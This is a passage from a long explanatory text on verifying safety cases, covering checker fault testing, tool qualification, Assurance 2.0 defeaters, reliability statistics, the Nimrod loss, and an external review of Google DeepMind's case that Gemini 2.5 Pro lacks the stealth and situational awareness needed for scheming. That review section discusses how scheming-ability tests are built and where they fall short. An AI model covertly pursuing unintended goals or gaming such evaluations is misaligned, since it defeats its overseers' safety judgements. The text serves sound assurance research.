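The reconstruction's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team already knew the kinds of fault when it built the cases. In a harder test, an AI agent, Google's Gemini, designed and corrupted records using a description of the rules and some sample archives. The main pipeline caught 25 of the 39 corrupted records and accepted 12 as clean. It also rejected three of the 16 valid records. Kadu and colleagues kept the original scores but dispute 19 of Gemini's expected verdicts, so the true error rate is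 uncertain.

All these tools read the same archives, so a forger who changed every copy of a record consistently could get past all of the tools, however different their code is. Hash chains don't expose entries that were false from the start, so the developer also needs a source that the forger doesn't control, such as the hospital's corridor camera.

### Testing the checker with deliberate faults

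Developers often test a checker by confirming that it accepts a good system and rejects a bad one. Xu and Tao (2026) show in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* that a checker can pass this test and still miss a fault. Their checker had 11 tests for software that rebuilds a chat display from messages that may arrive late, twice or out of order. It accepted a correct version and rejected one with six faults. But when they removed only the code that recognises repeated messages, all 11 tests still passed, because every repeated message in the tests also carried a sequence number and another part of the software discarded it as out of date.

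Xu and Tao added a twelfth test and froze the set. Someone who hadn't seen the test inputs then specified ten new faults, and the tests caught five. Three of the missed faults escaped because no test input made the faulty code behave differently from the correct code. The other two corrupted the software's internal state but did not affect anything the tests examined. Xu and Tao then added five inputs and caught all ten faults, though this shows only that they had fixed the known gaps.

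A perfect score on familiar faults can therefore be misleading. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks, none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work got through. When they froze the checks and tried new kinds of damage, 23.3% of the damaged work got through. Their method also can't create cases of self-attestation, because it damages only the agent's work, not the code that judges it. A developer should reserve some faults for the final test and have someone else write them.

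### Faults in the checker and its trusted base

The fewer components a checker's result depends on, the fewer places a fault can go unnoticed. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) applies this idea to solvers, large programs that can report, for example, that no attack on a system exists. Such an answer is hard to inspect directly, but the solver can also provide a certificate, a list of small steps that a much simpler program can check.

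Suppose a solver reports that no values of x and y satisfy all four of these conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate needs two steps. If x is false, condition 1 makes y true and condition 2 makes y false, so x must be true. But if x is true, condition 3 makes y true and condition 4 makes y false, so no values work. The checker only has to confirm each step, not search for the argument. If it accepts only valid steps, it won't accept a false answer from a solver with a bug.

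Philipp had AI agents write most of the certificate checkers in pairs, with a formal proof for each checker. The work exposed faults in five solvers and three existing proof checkers. It also showed that a proof can leave out the final step, which produces the result users see. In one test, a checker with its two exit commands swapped still passed formal verification, although it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate. Philipp then extended the proof to cover the choice of exit command.

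The trusted base still includes the core of the proof assistant, the compilers, the programs that read input files and the human review of specifications. Each product comes with a list of what its users have to trust. In tests with planted faults, the proved checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforced the working rules let faults through in six places, which Philipp then fixed. A small trusted base also doesn't help if people approve the wrong specification, because every program will then enforce it.

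Later programs must also act on a correct verdict. Xia and colleagues describe a test in which one program found an error and reported failure, but the next program used the faulty file anyway. They added three controls and tested them on 19 constructed faults. Stopping after any failure prevented 11 from reaching the judge. Checking the files again just before use stopped four more, and requiring every tool result to match a call stopped another three. The last fault was an outdated script that never ran. For the robot, the equivalent would be a release program that installs only builds with a current pass.

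### Tool qualification in aviation

Aviation has a formal procedure for deciding how far to trust a checking tool. According to Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools, developers must qualify any tool they use to meet a DO-178C objective if they don't verify its output. The guidance for qualifying tools is in a companion document, DO-330. The US Federal Aviation Administration recognises DO-330 in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) as part of an acceptable but not mandatory way to show compliance.

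The amount of work depends on what a tool error could do and how critical the aircraft software is. Level A is the most critical, and TQL-1 is the strictest of five tool qualification levels:

| Effect of a tool error | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Could miss an error, and the tool's result also replaces other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
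| Could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

*DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013) explains the middle row. Aviation relies on several layers of checking, and a developer who uses a tool's result to drop another layer needs more confidence in the tool. At TQL-4, the requirements must describe everything the tool does, and someone must verify that the tool meets them.

If these rules applied to the hospital robot, a program that only saved an engineer from comparing hashes by hand would fall in the bottom row. It would move to the middle row if the developer also treated a pass from the program as a reason to skip a separate review of the simulations.

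Qualification addresses several causes of a wrong pass. The user has to test the tool in the setting where it will run, which could reveal that it is reading the wrong folder. Reviewers must also check whether the tool's requirements are complete enough for the developer's intended use. But the qualification applies only to that use, and it depends on what the reviewers think to ask. If none of them asks where the robot's gap measurement starts, a qualified checker could still accept 35 cm from the sensor as 35 cm from the bumper.

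## Who judges whether the evidence supports the claim?

Suppose the developer corrects the hospital robot's gap measurement, so that every file in the case is genuine, current and consistent. To support the claim that the robot detects people in time, the developer has attached a report of 200 braking tests on the corridor floor. The report is accurate, but the testers triggered the brakes by radio, so it provides no evidence about detection. A checker that examines only files and links would still pass the case.

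To catch this, someone has to know what the tests measured and what the claim means. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) splits the judgement into two steps. The first goes from the evidence to a claim about something measured, such as "the robot stopped within 0.5 metres in all 200 tests". The second goes from there to a claim about something useful, such as "the brakes are strong enough for this floor". Once the author writes out both steps, a reader can easily see that the braking tests don't support any claim about detection.

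### Three reasons to doubt the robot's case

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. The robot's case might face these three:

| What it challenges | Defeater | Kind | Possible answer |
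|---|---|---|---|
| The claim that the robot stops before contact | A porter saw the robot hit the footrest of a wheelchair | Rebutting | Find and fix the cause, then test again |
| The field-test log | The people who stepped out were wearing reflective vests, which the sensors detect easily | Undercutting | Repeat the test in ordinary clothes |
| The step from simulation to the hospital | The simulated people walk upright, but some patients lean on drip stands | Undercutting | Simulate such patients, or narrow the claim |

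The case could pass every artifact check with all three doubts unanswered. If someone enters the doubts in the case, a program can block approval until they are answered, but a person has to identify them first, by listening to the porter or noticing the vests.

A defeater can also be wrong. If the porter saw an older robot, the collision doesn't count against this one. The developer should still keep the report and the answer in the case, so the next reviewer doesn't have to investigate the collision again.

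### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, requires the case to include a search for defeaters and restricts the argument to five kinds of step. Concretion makes a claim more precise, and substitution moves from a claim about one thing to a claim about another, such as from a design to the finished software. Decomposition and calculation split a claim into parts, and evidence incorporation connects a claim to evidence.

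Every step needs a written justification, which may refer to a side-claim stating a condition for the step to work. If c is the main claim, c₁ to cₙ are the smaller claims and w is the side-claim, the step must satisfy

(w ∧ c₁ ∧ … ∧ cₙ) → c.

If the side-claim and all the smaller claims are true, the main claim must be true. Suppose the developer argues that the robot stops for standing adults and for people in wheelchairs, and concludes that it stops for everyone. The side-claim must then be that everyone in the corridor is either a standing adult or in a wheelchair. A program can detect that this side-claim is missing. Once it is written down, any nurse who has seen a child visit the ward can say that it is false.

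With steps this strict, a program can check from the structure alone whether the top claim follows from the premises. In the basic case, the argument must be connected, have a single top claim and end in evidence or stated assumptions. People have to judge whether the premises are true.

The standard for this judgement is that the argument should be "indefeasible", meaning that the developers have looked for credible doubts and answered them thoroughly enough to be confident that none remain that could change the decision. Developers may leave small doubts in the case as "residual doubts" if they have identified them and are confident that they wouldn't change the decision. Developers and assessors can also use this standard to decide when to stop.

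On a page at SRI International, the research institute where he works, Rushby assigns the question of whether evidence justifies a belief to epistemology, the study of knowledge, and the reasoning built on the evidence to logic. That reasoning consists of simple steps that a machine can easily check. Intricate proofs, such as those written in a proof assistant, are included in the assurance case as evidence.

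Bloomfield and Rushby insist on strict logic because a looser step can hide a safety flaw. They argue that if the smaller claims only "strongly suggest" the main one, either the reasoning is wrong or a claim is missing.

People have to judge the steps of the argument as well as the evidence. The program confirms that the top claim follows if every step is correct, but someone has to read each justification and decide whether the step is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby's web page *Assurance 2.0* describes a tool, Clarissa, that can do some of this work by using a language model to translate claims into logic and then checking them for consistency and completeness. This may expose contradictions that are hard to see in prose, but someone has to check that the translation means the same as the original.

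Critics of "natural language deductivism" object that ordinary arguments aren't deductive. The name began as a pejorative, and Bloomfield and Rushby adopted it "with pride". The critics have a point about test evidence, because no number of simulated encounters guarantees what will happen in a real corridor. Assurance 2.0 moves this uncertainty into a side-claim, such as "the simulated encounters represent those in the hospital". The side-claim is no more certain than the original step, but it shows reviewers the assumption they would have to accept.

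The search for doubts is also limited by what the people doing it think of. A team that never thinks of drip stands can honestly report that it has answered every credible doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the standard is very demanding, and for this reason they recommend examining a case from several perspectives.

### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and where it is running. It then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

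*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of this argument using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. To avoid groupthink, they first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then checked the argument's structure, modelled the system, worked out how it could cause harm and weighed the evidence. They also developed three "counter-cases", or arguments that the safety case didn't justify its conclusion. Google DeepMind clarified the top claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise had little involvement.

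The review listed several structural faults, and a program could have found at least part of each one:

| Fault | Example | What a program could find |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete top claim | The claim covers all severe harm, but the text argues only about scheming | The unfilled placeholders "Model X" and "Deployment Y", but probably not the difference in scope |
| Undefined terms | "Severe harm" and "basic situational awareness" | A marked term with no definition, but not a vague definition |
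| Either-or argument | Lacking either ability counts as enough for safety | The "or", if the author encodes it |
| Missing side-claims | Nothing justifies the individual steps | A step with no side-claim |
| No argument for using the evidence | Nothing explains why the test tasks reflect real scheming | Evidence attached directly to a claim |
| Unresolved defeaters | The human test scores used for comparison are few and noisy | Any defeater with the status "open" |

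The program could find these faults only if the case recorded side-claims and defeaters as separate items. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a trial case for a coding agent in which both are labelled separately. The result also depends on the program's rules. Denney and Pai's rules for GSN let authors attach evidence directly to a goal. The reviewers counted this as a fault, but a program using those rules would have accepted it.

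Google DeepMind had itself raised at least ten of the defeaters on the reviewers' list. It still expected the case to hold in the near future, but did not measure the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. A program that blocked cases with open defeaters would have stopped this one because of the developer's own doubts. The program could also have enforced an expiry date, since the case was meant to cover only the model's immediate successors within four months.

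Other findings required people to understand the tests. The case relied on eleven tests of situational awareness, but in nine of them the model had to realise that it couldn't complete a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests, whereas a checker would have counted eleven complete reports.

The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to the premise that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. One was the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. This contradicts the premise as worded, but because it was an accident, it is weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage. The other was a 2012 software error at the trading firm Knight Capital, which caused losses of more than $460 million. That is well below the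 reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm, so external reviews need checking too.

The review doesn't establish that Assurance 2.0 finds more faults than careful reading. Bloomfield helped create the method, and no second team reviewed the case without it. The reviewers had already found many of the concerns in their first, unstructured reading, although they had studied the method the week before.

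It was also unclear whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. The reviewers praised its unusually explicit argument but judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. Some of the faults would matter less in a research paper.

### Can a number express how well evidence supports a claim?

A reviewer can estimate the strength of evidence e for a claim c by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

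P(e | c) / P(e | not c).

Suppose a robot with a good person detector has a 90% chance of passing a field test, and one with a poor detector has a 30% chance. The ratio of these chances is 3, so a pass gives some support to the claim that the detector is good. If the testers wear reflective vests, the poor detector's chance might rise to 80%. The ratio then falls to about 1.1, and a pass barely supports the claim, although the log looks the same.

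Barrett and colleagues used this kind of comparison but reported the results on a five-step verbal scale from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini performed poorly on the chosen tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment. They didn't report numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right things. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the process valuable but the outputs "not directly useful".

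*Certus* (2025), which presents a language for assessing confidence, lists further problems with numerical scores. A decision-maker may not know whether a confidence of 0.93 is acceptable, and experts in the same field may give the same evidence different weights. Few methods can account for defeaters, and there is little empirical evidence that their results are trustworthy. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also cites Graydon and Holloway's finding that numerical methods can produce implausible results.

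Combining scores adds another judgement. Suppose the robot's top claim needs ten smaller claims to be true, and reviewers are 95% confident in each:

| How the possible errors are related | Confidence that all ten claims are true |
|---|---|
| All the claims are true or false together | 95% |
| The errors are independent | 60% |
| No two errors can occur together | 50% |

The reviewers' confidence in the individual claims is the same in every row, but the top claim looks nearly certain in the first row and no more likely to be true than false in the last. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives different calculations for different degrees of dependence, but someone still has to decide which calculation fits the case.

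A simpler measure counts how many of the known defeaters the developer has resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that confidence should grow as this number does, but the measure doesn't define by how much. If the robot's developer has resolved nine of ten defeaters, the score is 9 out of 10, even if the unresolved one is the wheelchair collision. The developer could raise the score to 99 out of 100 by adding 90 trivial defeaters and resolving them all.

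In *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby apply probabilities only to cases that are already logically sound, mainly for less critical systems and residual doubts. The method's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), usually recommends ratings such as "low", "medium" and "high" over numbers. These avoid false precision, but reviewers can disagree about them just as easily. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* says that Bloomfield and Rushby leave practitioners to decide how much evidence is enough.

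Numerical scores may be more useful for tracking one system over time. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) points out that a qualitative defeater either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged. If the robot's near misses rise from one a month to three, a numerical score can fall gradually and prompt an inspection before anyone has grounds to reject the claim. Using a score to approve the robot in the first place is harder to justify, because approval depends on the exact value.

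### Language models as reviewers

Reviews like the one of Google DeepMind's case take a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried using language models to do them. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four assurance cases. Each model reviewed each case on four criteria, including its structure and the strength of its argument. The team used three styles of prompt and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

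One member of the team rated all the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). DeepSeek-R1 did best when given step-by-step instructions and an example, with averages of about 1.2 for informativeness, 1.9 for coherence and 2.7 for usefulness. Its reviews were therefore better at explaining supposed problems than at helping to fix the case.

Yu and colleagues measured how well the models' scores for the cases agreed with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the results ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. The measure treats neighbouring scores, such as 2 and 3, as a complete disagreement, so it may understate how closely the models agreed. Even so, the results give no reason to treat several matching reviews as reliable confirmation. The study didn't measure how often the models agreed with human reviewers, because there was no agreed list of faults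 to compare against.

Some of the models' mistakes were about simple structure. The case for a pain-relief pump used the label "G3" for two different goals, only one of which had supporting evidence. In one review, Gemini reported that neither did. All four models sometimes missed undeveloped goals or repeated labels, which an ordinary program can always find.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these mistakes are weak evidence about current models. The lack of correct answers to compare against is a more lasting problem. Researchers could get around it by planting known faults in good cases, then counting how many each model finds and how many false alarms it raises.

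More recent work has automated the next step, judging the quality of defeaters that a language model suggests. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) compares automated and human ratings on assurance cases for a car's adaptive cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. The automated ratings were more consistent than those of the human experts, who often disagreed. This doesn't show that the automated ratings were accurate, since a program that gave every defeater the same rating would be perfectly consistent.

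For now, it makes sense to use an ordinary program for structural checks and language models to suggest doubts. A model might well mention drip stands, and a person can then ask the ward whether patients use them in the corridor. Ruling out a false alarm takes only a few minutes.

### Defeater Cards

Reviewers also need a way to record doubts so that others can follow them up. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for each defeater, based on 16 criteria drawn from 46 papers and their own experience. The form records what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the developers will deal with it. It also includes the defeater's version and status, and any risk that will remain.

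In one example, a drone must detect nearby aircraft while flying out of its operator's sight. The safety argument assumes that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. According to the card, combining poorly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors. The card lists partly hidden objects and radar clutter as the causes, and glare near the horizon as an example of the conditions in which the problem appears. The proposed remedy is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun.

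A program could check that no field is empty and that the challenged claim exists. The second check would be useful even here, because the card labels the claim C3.2 and the accompanying text labels it G1.2. A program could also reopen a card after a relevant software update. But a person has to notice that keeping the camera away from the sun may reduce glare without affecting radar clutter.

Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on the drone and on a molecular device, and published twelve more cards covering seven systems. They haven't yet studied how other engineers use the cards. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers make a case look strong by leaving out serious doubts or concentrating on minor ones. A card can make a recorded doubt easier to follow up, but it doesn't prevent developers from leaving doubts out.

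### Assessing cases for automated vehicles

*Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2026) offers guidance for scoring the claims and evidence in safety cases for automated vehicles. SAE International, an engineering association, published it as a technical paper, not a standard. Assessors give each claim one score for procedural support, meaning that the organisation has a documented process, and another for implementation support, meaning that it has followed the process. They assess the status of each piece of evidence separately.

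For the hospital robot, a written schedule of monthly brake inspections would give procedural support to the claim that engineers maintain the brakes. Completed inspection sheets would give implementation support. A program could compare the sheets with the schedule and report any that are missing, but an engineer would have to decide whether monthly inspections are frequent enough.

Schnelle and colleagues intend the results mainly for a company's own decisions about what to improve. They call the method "not conclusive on its own" and present it as a starting point for a broader "Case Credibility Assessment". *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes the version of this assessment that the driverless-car company Waymo uses. Waymo works down from the top claim to judge whether the argument is reasonable, and up from the evidence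 to judge whether it is representative and applies to the claim.

*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) adds a comparison with cases that other experts have already reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case. Wagner has used the method on cases from several autonomous vehicle developers. The comparison can reveal missing topics that the assessors might not think of themselves. It works less well for dangers specific to one setting, because a case written for driverless cars is unlikely to mention, for example, drip stands.

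## Does a pass show that the system will behave safely?

Suppose reviewers accept the hospital robot's evidence as relevant, and the checker confirms that all 1,000 simulated encounters ended without contact. Checking these records can't establish that the robot will be safe in the hospital next year. To predict that from the past results, the developer has to assume that the tests resemble real use, that the runs are independent, that the system hasn't changed, and that someone would have noticed any failure.

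### What 1,000 clean runs can show

Suppose the robot has the same chance p of hitting someone in every encounter. The chance of n encounters without a collision is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 1,000 encounters the bound is about 0.003. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. But in a hospital with 200 encounters a day, a rate of 0.003 would mean about three collisions every five days, so the clean record doesn't rule out a dangerous robot. To show a rate below one in a million this way, the developer needs about three million clean encounters, which would take the hospital 41 years.

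Even the modest bound of 0.3% depends on all four assumptions. Each row of this table breaks one of them and keeps the other three:

| Assumption | How it might fail | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The tests resemble use | One in ten people in the hospital has a drip stand, and nobody in the tests did | About 10% |
| The runs are independent | The 1,000 runs are really 50 encounters, each with 20 trivial variations that never affect the result | About 6% |
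| The system hasn't changed | Engineers installed new software after the tests | None without a further argument |
| Somebody would notice a failure | The contact sensor misses half of all collisions | 0.6% |

Exact replay is an extreme failure of independence. If the developer replays each of the 1,000 runs 3,000 times, the log will show three million clean runs, and the formula will return a bound of one in a million. The robot has still met only 1,000 situations, so the bound should stay at 0.3%. (In a simulator whose results vary, repeats do add some information, but only about those same situations.)

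Replay can still expose a recording error. If it shows that a run recorded as clean ended in a collision, the developer has one failure in 1,000 runs and the bound rises to about 0.47%.

### Why testing can't reach very low failure rates

The standard requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. This may sound excessive, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years it still means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. They then ask what a tester can conclude from t₀ hours without a failure. For someone who starts with no opinion about the system, the probability of surviving another t hours is

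R(t) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. The same holds for longer periods, so a tester who wants an even chance of a billion further hours without a failure must first observe a billion.

Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testing would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers running one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies would shorten the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten.

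Finding and fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

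Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, estimate that developers would need to drive autonomous cars hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. One of their calculations gives 8.8 billion miles, which would take 100 test cars about 400 years. In a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones called that figure silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Jones was addressing a different question, because a regulator has to decide, before 100,000 cars are on the road, whether to allow mass use.

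A better way to shorten the wait is to count events more common than deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggests counting crashes, since seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. Reading from Kalra and Paddock's graph, he finds that one million miles would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is no worse than for human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars could drive that far in a year. The hospital robot's developer could likewise count stops that left less than 30 cm of clearance. But the ratio of minor to serious events may differ between people and machines. For example, a robot that almost never brushes anyone might still hit, at full speed, the few people it fails to detect.

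### What earlier evidence can add

Developers start with some knowledge of the system. For the robot, they have a proof about its stopping controller, a hazard list and engineers who have built similar machines. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can usefully quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that engineers who merely follow a standard in such a case may miss chances to reduce risk.

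A fuller version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula includes the tester's prior belief. In its simplest form, if the tester initially gives the system an even chance of surviving b hours, t₀ hours of testing without a failure raise that figure to b + t₀. Suppose the target is 1,000,000 hours and the developer can test for only 1,000. If b is already 1,000,000, the test raises the figure to 1,001,000, so nearly all of the tester's confidence comes from prior belief.

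So the prior belief needs its own justification, and Littlewood and Strigini find the usual sources weak. If a company's development method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that it fails on the next project is still one in twelve. Even this estimate assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

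It is also hard to state a prior belief in full. An engineer may be able to defend "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in a million" but not to say how the other 10% is spread over worse rates. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues work out what an assessor can cautiously conclude from such statements. Conservative Bayesian inference applies the same idea to test results. It uses the prior belief that is least favourable to the system while still fitting the engineer's statement.

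Let c be the engineer's confidence that the rate is at most y, and let r be the highest rate the hospital will accept, where r is greater than y. In the least favourable case, the rate is either exactly y, with probability c, or just above r. After n clean encounters, the confidence that the robot meets the hospital's limit is at least

c(1 − y)ⁿ / [c(1 − y)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − r)ⁿ].

With c at 90% and y at one in a million, the results are:

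| Highest acceptable rate | Before testing | After 1,000 clean encounters | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 96.1% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 90.9% | 96.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 90.1% | 90.8% |

Testing meaningfully affects the answer in the top row, but the answer in the bottom row is almost entirely the engineer's opinion. A checker can confirm that somebody signed the statement of 90%, but not that the engineer had good grounds for it.

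Strigini and his colleagues have since applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars, including cars whose software or use has changed. He reports that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence in a car after it has driven safely still depends heavily on confidence in it beforehand. He accepts that the assumption of an unchanging system is usually wrong, but finds the calculation useful because a claim that fails under ideal conditions will also fail under real ones.

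Another response is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite a British nuclear guideline that doesn't allow anyone to assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needs separate protection. The hospital could lower the robot's speed and add a soft bumper that cuts the power on contact. A missed detection would then be less likely to injure anyone, and the developer wouldn't have to show that missed detections almost never happen.

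### Simulating the rare encounters

Three million encounters would take decades in a corridor, but if each simulation takes one second, 1,000 processors can finish them in 50 minutes. Butler and Finelli recognised this possibility. They calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the one-in-a-billion target in 16 days, but they thought real-time systems seldom worked like that. For a robot that meets a person every few minutes, fast simulation removes much of the difficulty of running enough encounters, but it doesn't show whether the simulated people resemble real ones.

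Most simulated encounters are also uninformative. DNV (2026), a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, warns that ordinary testing can use most of its resources on uneventful scenarios and reveal little about how likely failure is. One remedy is importance sampling, which simulates dangerous encounters more often than they occur in operation and then adjusts the estimated failure rate to account for the difference.

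Suppose that in one encounter in 1,000, somebody steps out less than a metre ahead of the robot. In 1,000 ordinary simulations, the developer would expect one such close encounter. If the developer instead makes 500 of the 1,000 simulations close encounters and the robot fails in five of them, its failure rate in close encounters is about 1%. Since close encounters make up 0.1% of all encounters, they contribute about one failure per 100,000 encounters.

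The other 500 simulations, all of ordinary encounters, ended without a collision, which shows only that the failure rate in such encounters is probably below 0.6%. Because ordinary encounters make up nearly all of the total, the robot's overall failure rate is one in 100,000 only if the developer has another reason, such as a proof, to think that the robot can't fail in them. The result also depends on the estimate that one encounter in 1,000 is close. If five in 1,000 are close, the contribution from close encounters is five times as large.

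To choose which encounters to emphasise, the developer needs a theory of what causes failures. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes writing that theory in a form that a program can check. A structural causal model states how each variable depends on its causes. For the hospital robot, sunlight and floor polish might cause glare, glare might delay detection, and late detection and worn tyres might each reduce the gap. If the hospital then puts in larger windows, a program can follow the causal links from sunlight to detection and mark the detection tests for review, while leaving the braking tests alone.

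Zou and colleagues combine these causal links with fixed rules and probabilities in models intended for analysing hazards, deriving requirements and monitoring a system in use. They illustrate the method with driving examples but haven't shown that it reduces accidents. A model of this kind can also leave out a cause if nobody knows about it, for example that drip stands confuse the sensors. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, analyse where the uncertainty in such safety arguments comes from. They say the remedies they discuss may narrow the gap with conventional systems if engineers combine them.

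### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and reached a hot air duct. The crew couldn't get to that part of the aircraft, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence drew up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. An independent inquiry under the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined it in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that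 the work was complete. The fire risk from the duct was listed as hazard H73, but nobody had assessed it properly, and the project team later rated it "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

According to the summary, many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This argument from failure-free running relied on assumptions that didn't hold. BAE Systems' predecessor had added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989, and the aircraft were ageing and flying more. The record wasn't failure-free either, with fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and the rupture of a similar duct on another Nimrod in 2004. FlightGlobal reports that the air force had identified the fire risk in the mid-1980s, during flight tests of a different version of the aircraft,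 but had taken no corrective action on the fleet that included XV230.

An artifact checker would have caught some of this:

| What went wrong | What a checker could have done |
|---|---|
| BAE Systems left many hazards open or unclassified | Blocked the handover, if a rule required a final status for every hazard |
| QinetiQ signed without reading the reports | Asked for the hashes of the reports that the signature covered, but not shown that anyone had read them |
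| A duct ruptured on another Nimrod | Reopened H73, if the incident report named the part in a form the program could match |
| The project team rated H73 "Tolerable" | Nothing: the entry was complete |

Blocking the handover in 2004 could have saved the crew if someone had used the delay to look at the duct. But the quickest way to clear a warning about an open hazard is to give the hazard a rating. The project team eventually did that, so the finished case would have passed with the fatal hazard still present.

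In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) criticised audits that examine how a safety case was written instead of its substance. He also complained of cases so long that nobody could find the main dangers in them, and of writers who had never seen the aircraft. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write the Nimrod safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. He still called safety cases "invaluable". He wanted the ministry to rename them "risk cases", keep them short, and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major part in writing them.

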